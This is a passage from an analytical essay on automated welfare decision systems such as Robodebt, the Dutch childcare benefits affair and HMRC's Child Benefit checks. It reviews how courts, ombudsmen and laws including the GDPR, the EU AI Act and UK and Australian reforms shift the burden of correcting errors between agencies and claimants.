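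A tribunal ruling settles one person's case, and the agency can keep applying its own view of the law to others. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on how Social Services was recalculating debts affected by income apportionment, another way of dividing wages between benefit periods. That October the department said it would keep reviewing the debts under its own interpretation. A department that believes, perhaps rightly, that a tribunal has made a mistake can appeal and let a court decide. The Federal Court made this point about Robodebt when it approved the first settlement.

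### What the Ombudsman did not receive

An ombudsman can look for patterns across many complaints, but needs the agency's documents to do it. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, Social Services left the 2014 legal advice out of its first reply. In its second reply, the department claimed that the advice had been about a different proposal and that later changes had removed the need for legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to.

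A complete reply might have led to a less favourable report, but any investigator could also have pressed the question of whether the scheme was legal. Holmes's preface describes four bodies as ineffective in hindering the scheme: the Ombudsman, the tribunal, the information commissioner's office and the body that oversees government lawyers.

### The Dutch parliament and its highest court

The Dutch parliament could have changed the law for everyone at once, and the country's highest administrative court, the Council of State, could have changed how officials applied it. Instead, both supported the harsh treatment of parents for years. The Council also advises on bills, and according to Bouwmeester, it warned when the law was being drafted that leaving out a hardship clause could lead to grave injustices. The government left it out anyway. Legislators knew that parents would sometimes estimate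 their income wrongly, and they deliberately made parents bear that risk.

After the Bulgarian fraud affair in 2013, parliament unanimously passed a tougher law within six months. The junior finance minister had warned that rigid rules could hurt innocent people, but most members called for even stricter ones. When a few members later began asking questions, the government refused to release documents, saying they contained personal opinions on policy. It also gave parliament incomplete information about its use of second nationality as a risk factor. This secrecy only partly excuses parliament, because the National Ombudsman had reported on the harm to claimants in 2013, 2015 and 2017.

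Some parents waited years for the tax office to deal with their objections. If they then went to court, the Council of State consistently overruled lower courts that read the law more leniently, even though it had warned as an adviser that the law was harsh. The tax office took each of these rulings as confirmation that it had to demand full repayment.

In October 2019 it changed its position in two judgments, holding that the existing law let the tax office decide how much to reclaim and that the consequences for parents must not be disproportionate. Its president admitted in January 2021 that the judiciary had gone along with the failures of parliament and government for too long.

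### Is distance the cause?

Norway's experience is strong evidence that distance from claimants is not the main cause of these mistakes. From at least 2012 to 2019, its welfare agency breached European rules by requiring people on benefits to stay in the country. Bouwmeester reports at least 2,400 wrongful demands for repayment and 80 wrongful fraud convictions, some of which led to prison. Criminal courts see defendants face to face and examine each case in far more detail than a benefit office does, but this did not help people in Norway because the courts had misunderstood the same rules as the agency.

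Officials close to claimants can also treat them unfairly on their own initiative. Sanford Schram and colleagues gave welfare case managers in Florida descriptions of imaginary clients and varied details such as their names and past records. In *Deciding to Discipline* (2009), they found that a previous penalty made case managers more likely to recommend cutting a Black client's benefit, but not a white client's. State records also showed that a previous penalty counted more heavily against Black clients.

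Distant institutions have also stopped several harmful systems. A Federal Court case forced the Australian government to admit that Robodebt was unlawful, and a federal judge rejected Idaho's care budget formula. The judges were further from claimants than any caseworker, but they could hold agencies accountable for their decisions.

Outside bodies without that power often achieved much less. New York's auditors strongly criticised the labour department's fraud system but could not enforce their findings, and a bill to change the system never got a vote in the state Senate. Dedyaev found that nine years of evaluations, press investigations and federal scrutiny did not change any of the six features the study tracked in Allegheny. Michigan stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, and much of the later litigation was about compensation, so Dedyaev overstates the case in saying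 that the state's system took nine years of litigation to turn off.

Deliberate deception explains part of what happened in Australia. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six people investigated, Withnell and Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four had not. The Commission did not refer the two for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence. Their conduct helps explain why Social Services and the Ombudsman lacked important facts, but not why the departments ignored tribunal rulings they already had. Distance also made the deception easier, since the Ombudsman had to rely on the department's account of its own legal advice.

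Budget pressure helps explain why mistakes that bring in money tend to last. A system that overpaid hundreds of thousands of people by A$4,100 each would probably have alarmed the finance department within a year. But tight budgets don't always lead a government to put the cost of errors on claimants. In Washington State, a system that identifies young people leaving foster care who may become homeless remained focused on support despite fiscal pressure. Legislators strengthened that aim in 2018 and again in 2022, when they also provided more money.

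Harsh law is the weakest general explanation of these. Robodebt broke the law, and Missouri's refusals violated both food assistance law and the constitution. Even in the Netherlands, where the statute was severe, the Council of State later interpreted it as allowing proportionate recovery. But as long as officials and judges believed the law left them no choice, their belief did as much harm as if it had been true.

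HMRC's managers were as far from claimants as Robodebt's, yet they changed their Child Benefit checks within weeks of public complaints. Robodebt continued for almost three years after heavy public criticism began. HMRC's problem was easier to fix, because it could keep the checks and clear many parents by searching payroll records it already held. HMRC's critics may also have found a more sympathetic audience, because millions of British families receive Child Benefit, while Australian ministers had spent years talking about welfare fraud. Holmes heard evidence that such fraud was minuscule, but people who believed otherwise were less likely to trust a former claimant who said she owed nothing.

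## Which laws and designs move the burden back to the agency?

By mid-November 2025, HMRC had searched its own payroll records and restored Child Benefit to 5,327 families, without the parents having to send a document or make a call. If a right of appeal had been their only protection, each parent would have had to learn that it existed, work out what HMRC had got wrong, and prove it.

One simple way to judge a remedy is by who has to act to get an error corrected. Rights to notice, an explanation and an appeal are valuable, but the claimant usually has to invoke them. Requiring an agency to check its records before it stops a payment, or to search its past decisions for mistakes, also protects people who never complain.

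### American due process

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York could not end someone's welfare payments without first offering a hearing. The city had given recipients a week's notice and let them object in writing, but the Court thought most recipients could not write well enough to argue a case. The Court required notice with reasons, a chance to speak and question witnesses, and an impartial official.

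Under this ruling, payment continues until the hearing. The Court reasoned that someone who has lost her income has to spend her time finding food and cannot easily fight the agency as well. Today, though, a recipient usually has to request the hearing quickly, often within ten days, to keep her payments, and she may have to repay them if she loses.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) narrowed the rule. The Court let the government stop disability insurance payments before a hearing, although claimants waited more than a year for one. It reasoned that these benefits are not based on financial need and that disputes about them depend mostly on medical reports. A dissenting judge noted that George Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure. American courts now weigh the person's interest, the risk of error, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government.

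Courts consider the risk of error across cases in general, so lawyers can use statistics about a whole system as evidence. In cases such as *Holmes v. Knodell* in Missouri and *K.W. v. Armstrong* in Idaho, courts ordered changes that helped people who had never sued. But someone had to sue first, and claimants who win damages, as in *Bauserman*, receive them years after the state took their money.

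### The SyRI judgment

Dutch campaigners challenged the whole of Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) without having to show that it had made a mistake about anyone. SyRI was a legal and technical framework that combined government records to find possible fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how it worked. Agencies chose a risk model and sent their data to a body called the Information Bureau, which replaced names with codes, linked the records and compared them with the model. The Bureau then restored the identities of people who looked suspicious and sent their details to the social affairs ministry for further analysis.

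SyRI could use 17 categories of data. The government gave a few examples of warning signs, such as a bank balance that rose sharply within a year, but kept the model, the algorithm and the ministry's method of analysis secret, even from the judges. Six organisations sued, including a trade union and a council representing benefit clients.

In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But it objected to the secrecy and noted that the law did not require anyone to tell people that the system had flagged them.

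Because the organisations brought the lawsuit, claimants did not have to prove a wrong they might not have known about. However, Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius stress that the court judged one piece of legislation in its particular circumstances and said little about fraud detection in general. It did not ban risk scoring or decide what evidence an agency needs before it stops a payment. The tax office's childcare benefit systems were separate, and the parents caught up in them still had to clear their own names.

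### Decisions made solely by a machine

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, generally bans decisions with legal or similarly serious effects if they are based solely on automated processing. The most important exception for welfare agencies allows national law to authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. An agency can also avoid the ban by having an official approve each result, because the decision is then not based "solely" on automated processing.

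The EU's Court of Justice made that second route harder in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get a useful explanation from either firm, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

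The same reasoning could apply to a benefit agency whose officials nearly always follow a risk score or a care level. It is less likely to apply to DWP's advances model, because caseworkers there examine the evidence without seeing the score. The SCHUFA case concerned credit, so its effect on welfare is still an inference.

In a 2025 case about another credit firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand of how a system used their data. It suggested that an explanation might be enough if it showed how different data would have changed the result. The man in the earlier care example could then learn that scoring 1 instead of 0 for getting out of bed would have given him 20 hours a week instead of 12. He would still have to ask for the explanation and then get the score changed.

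The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reported in the summer that they were still under negotiation. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

### The EU AI Act

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act puts more of the burden on agencies. It classes as high-risk any AI system that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. According to Recital 58, claimants typically depend on this support and are vulnerable in relation to the authorities.

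Developers of high-risk systems and the agencies that use them will have duties that apply even if no one complains. Developers will have to manage risks, test the quality of their data and build in logs. Agencies will have to assign oversight to trained people with the authority to disregard or reverse a result. Before first using a system, agencies will also have to assess its likely effect on people's fundamental rights. The amending law published on EUR-Lex lets them reuse parts of an existing data protection assessment for this and requires the EU's AI Office to supply a questionnaire.

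The EU AI Act's high-risk rules for benefits do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a week earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gives developers and public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, unless the design of those systems changes significantly before then. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists the same deadlines. An agency could therefore run an existing model for more than three and a half years before these rules bind it.

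The Act also leaves out much of the software that has harmed claimants. Its definition of AI does not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, so it would almost certainly exclude Robodebt's division by 26 and Universal Credit's monthly calculation. It is less clear whether the definition covers a care formula with weights estimated from data. Guidance from the European Commission also excludes software that only suggests and pre-fills applications, or only recommends who should assess one. That seems sensible for tools that save claimants work, but a badly designed form can stop eligible people from applying even though it evaluates no one.

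*The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law* finds the Act disappointing at first but ultimately calls it a remarkable step forward. That is fair for learned models. But the value of a duty to provide human oversight depends on the evidence the overseer has, and an agency can complete a rights assessment and still send out a 73-question form.

### Britain's 2025 changes

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive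 data, such as health records.

The change may affect social security less than it seems to, because a 1998 law already lets a computer make benefit decisions. The safeguards matter more. According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, an organisation must tell people that it has used automation, let them make representations, offer meaningful human intervention and let them contest the decision. The organisation must tell people without being asked, but the other three safeguards protect only those who come forward.

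The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), began consulting on new guidance in March 2026. Under the draft, as Stevens & Bolton summarise it, a human counts as having made a decision only if that person had real authority, understood the result and could override it. By that standard, Australia's aged care assessors would not count as deciding someone's ongoing level of care. The ICO must also write a code of practice under regulations in force since 12 May. Burges Salmon expected the code later in the year (*Automated decision making*, 2026).

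Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, wanted to give public bodies a duty that applied earlier in the process. His *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*, introduced in the 2024–26 session, would have required them to complete impact assessments and adopt transparency standards.

### Australia's promised framework

Australian agencies need express authority from Parliament to let software make a decision under an Act, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026). The government must obtain this authority before the system starts, which could have stopped Robodebt. The requirement protects claimants less once the authority exists. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* (2024) counted 46 instances of primary legislation that authorised automation,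 only some of which included safeguards.

These laws typically treat a minister or the head of a department as having made each decision, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel. This settles who is legally responsible, but it does not give a claimant someone to talk to, since the head of a department cannot read hundreds of thousands of files.

Brookes reported in *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform* that the government agreed in 2023 to consider a consistent legal framework. In July 2026 the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* committed it to "develop a framework" for federal agencies, under the Attorney-General. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, promised transparency and a clear code of practice across the public service, according to The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*. The announcement itself created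 no rules.

Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a separate bill, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, on 7 September 2026. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) says it would require human oversight and an override for high-risk decisions, and create a fast right to review. Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) describes a public register of the government's automated systems, with the Commonwealth Ombudsman in charge. A machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) adds that agencies would have to assess risks beforehand and that the Ombudsman could audit them. Audits would help people who don't complain. However, the bill has little chance without the government's support, and OPAX records no progress since the day it was introduced.

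Two other Australian measures help more modestly. After Robodebt, Parliament passed the *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025*, which requires officials to help with the Ombudsman's investigations and widens access to agency records. This makes it harder for a department to withhold unfavourable legal advice from the Ombudsman, as Social Services did in 2017. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will also require agencies to describe in their privacy policies the automated decisions that significantly affect people. These include decisions about eligibility for benefits, according to Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making*.

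MLex's *Australian watchdog urges greater transparency in government AI use* (2026) reports that the Australian information commissioner's office examined 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions and found that only four had disclosed it as required. Even a complete privacy policy would help only claimants who read it and recognised that it applied to them.

### Does access to evidence matter more than an explanation?

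Most of these laws promise some sort of explanation. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that people also need evidence to check whether a decision was right. Stewart collected 168 legal cases from 19 countries, dated 2012 to 2025, about algorithmic decisions in areas such as jobs, credit and government benefits. Stewart counted a case as a success if it ended in a judgment or order for the affected people, a regulator's finding in their favour, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

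| Access to evidence about the system | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

Another 48 cases were still in progress. The six cases that failed despite full access to evidence were all claims against online platforms that American law shields from liability. Where people had some access to evidence, they won about equally often whether the organisation had explained its decision well, badly or not at all. Four people or groups received a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost.

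Stewart's study is best read as a description of how cases that reach lawyers and regulators tend to fail. Its figures do not show that giving people evidence would make them win, because lawyers avoid cases they cannot prove, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim looks strong. The coding adds to this problem. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable allegations, which is easier with a strong case. Only one person coded the cases, and only 11 resolved cases had no access. The tables are also slightly inconsistent, with 120 resolved cases in one and 121 in another.

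Stewart proposes letting people test the system themselves. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their own data to see whether the result changed. The man whose care was cut could change one answer at a time until he found the one that had reduced his care by eight hours. This would be far cheaper than the years of litigation it took to obtain Idaho's spreadsheet. But it would give claimants another task, which few could probably manage without an adviser. Stewart accepts this and suggests publicly funded testing services. For fraud detection, only licensed representatives would have access, so that fraudsters could not learn how to avoid being flagged.

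Being able to challenge a decision may also affect the psychological cost. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,198 people in Britain short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare and bail. For each area, participants were randomly assigned to read that humans did the work, that AI did it and brought benefits, or that AI did it and brought the same benefits along with a drawback. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far people were losing control over government decisions.

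The average was 4.14 when humans did the work and 5.36 when AI did it and its decisions were hard to contest. The AI version with only benefits scored about 0.36 above the human one, so the warning about contestability accounted for roughly 0.86 of the increase.

This was a well-powered experiment with hypotheses registered in advance, but it measured the general public's views about hypothetical government services, and its statements were about control in the country at large. Two other drawbacks, a lack of transparency and dependence on AI, produced almost the same scores (both 5.43), so people may simply have reacted to hearing something bad about AI. The experiment also didn't include a version in which an appeal was easy, so it can't show that a better appeal would make claimants feel less powerless.

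### Mashaw's case for managing accuracy

Jerry Mashaw doubted that better appeals could make a large benefit system fair. In *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974) and *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), which studied American disability benefits, he argued that an agency owes people a system that gets most decisions right initially. Hearings correct errors one at a time, for those who ask, and seldom change how the agency decides later claims. He therefore argued that managers should measure the accuracy, fairness and speed of ordinary decisions and use what they learn to improve the process.

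Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 claims, 5,000 of which are valid. If one in ten of those 5,000 people appeals and 60% of the appeals succeed, the agency corrects 300 errors and leaves 4,700. If it also thoroughly investigates a random sample of 1,000 refusals, it should find about 50 mistakes. If 30 of them come from the same out-of-date employment database, then that database caused roughly 3,000 wrong refusals overall (probably between 2,000 and 4,000, allowing for chance). The agency can stop relying on the database and reopen every refusal that used it, so thousands of people would get their money even if they never knew that anything had gone wrong.

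The results of a review depend on what the reviewers count as an error. If they check only whether staff followed the procedure, as American reviewers of food assistance can when someone misses an interview, a sample of cases will show the agency doing well even if it denied benefits to eligible people. Reviewers have to find out whether the person was eligible, which may mean contacting her. The overall error rate can also fall while a small group does worse. If errors fall from 5% to 4% overall but rise from 5% to 20% among people with one rare illness, managers who see only the total will miss the increase.

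Appeals are still necessary for this reason, and because a person with no income cannot wait for next year's sample. Mashaw recognised that people also want professional help and a chance to be heard, and that a system designed for accuracy gives them less of both. But his approach suits automated systems particularly well, because the same rule produces the same mistake each time. An agency that finds a few errors with a common cause can use them to find all the others.

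### Six design changes

Agencies could make several changes without new laws. The evidence for these changes comes mostly from before-and-after comparisons, which are weaker evidence than controlled trials.

The strongest evidence supports checking official records before contacting anyone. In HMRC's pilot, this check removed 527 of 4,183 matches before those parents lost a payment. When HMRC postponed the same check in the national rollout, it stopped payments to thousands of eligible families. Robodebt's managers could have made a similar check, because they had the legal power to ask employers for fortnightly wage figures.

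An agency can also keep paying existing claimants while it investigates. By July 2026, HMRC had found that about 14,400 of the claimants whose Child Benefit was suspended in 2025 were eligible and 9,300 were not. If each was receiving £100 a month, stopping all payments for a month would withhold £1.44 million from eligible families and £930,000 from ineligible ones. Continuing to pay everyone would instead put the risk on HMRC, which would have to recover the £930,000 and would not get all of it back. Since March 2026, HMRC has paid people for at least the first month of an enquiry.

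A new claim has no existing payment to continue, and someone who obtains an advance with a stolen identity may disappear with the money. DWP has a better reason to hold a suspicious advance for a day than HMRC had to stop paying parents who had received the benefit for years.

Keeping the original decision next to the revised one, as Mears recommended for Universal Credit, would help advisers, tribunals and auditors as well as claimants. Nobody appears to have measured its effect.

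Every result also needs an identifiable official who has the claimant's evidence, enough time to read it and the power to change the result before a letter goes out. If the official can act only on a formal request, the claimant still has to spot the mistake. The Australian override bill would let assessors correct a result that is too low. Patricia Sparrow of the Council on the Ageing, quoted in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), calls for "a real person with authority to review and change it".

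Agencies should count the people who give up. A website can record the page on which someone abandons an application, and a phone system can record who never got through. Congress required a similar count in 2023, when US states began rechecking the eligibility of everyone on Medicaid. States had to report each month how many people they had removed for procedural reasons, such as an unreturned form, so outsiders could see how many had lost coverage this way. The federal government could also order a state that broke the rules to pause those removals. Such counts do not show how many of the people were eligible, so an agency also has to telephone a sample and ask.

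Finally, claimants can help to design and test a system before it goes live. If HMRC had tried its European form on a few parents, they would probably have pointed out that they had no ticket for a flight they never took. But consultation works only if somebody can act on the answers. Amsterdam showed its Smart Check plans to a council that included benefit recipients and their advocates, who opposed the model. The city went ahead with the pilot anyway and dropped the model only after it had performed badly on real applicants. Such councils can also miss the people who find the process hardest, because those people are unlikely to volunteer.

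### Cost, delay and lost savings

These measures require staff. HMRC moved its payroll check to the end of the enquiry because it did not have enough experienced people, and an agency cannot hire them quickly. But the cost may be small compared with a programme's savings. If a payroll search takes half an hour and costs £15, checking all 23,794 suspended claims would have cost about £357,000, compared with the £60 million HMRC estimated it saved.

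Extra safeguards can also slow help for people who have not yet received any. Justice Hugo Black argued in his dissent in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that if governments found it hard to remove people from welfare, they would investigate longer before letting anyone on, leaving applicants destitute in the meantime. The Dutch compensation scheme shows how serious delay can be, since calculating each parent's actual losses would have taken another ten to twenty years.

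An agency can limit the delay by reviewing only doubtful results. Australia carried out more than 200,000 aged care assessments in 2024–25. If assessors disputed 5% of the results and a senior colleague spent two hours on each, the reviews would take 20,000 hours a year, or about 12 full-time staff. If assessors disputed half the results, the reviews would take about 120 staff, but the department would also know that its formula needed replacing.

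The objection about fraud is partly right. HMRC's telephone confirmations probably cleared some ineligible parents, and the Dutch compensation scheme may have paid many people who were not victims. Weaker demands for evidence cost money, and agencies should openly estimate how much. But they should not count money withheld from eligible people as a saving.

Fraud checks can still be justified when claimants' time is counted. If each of the 14,400 eligible parents spent four hours on the enquiry and an hour is worth £15, their time comes to £864,000, less than 2% of the £60 million. This estimate leaves out the harm done by missing payments, but it suggests that HMRC could take over most of the parents' work and still save a great deal of money.
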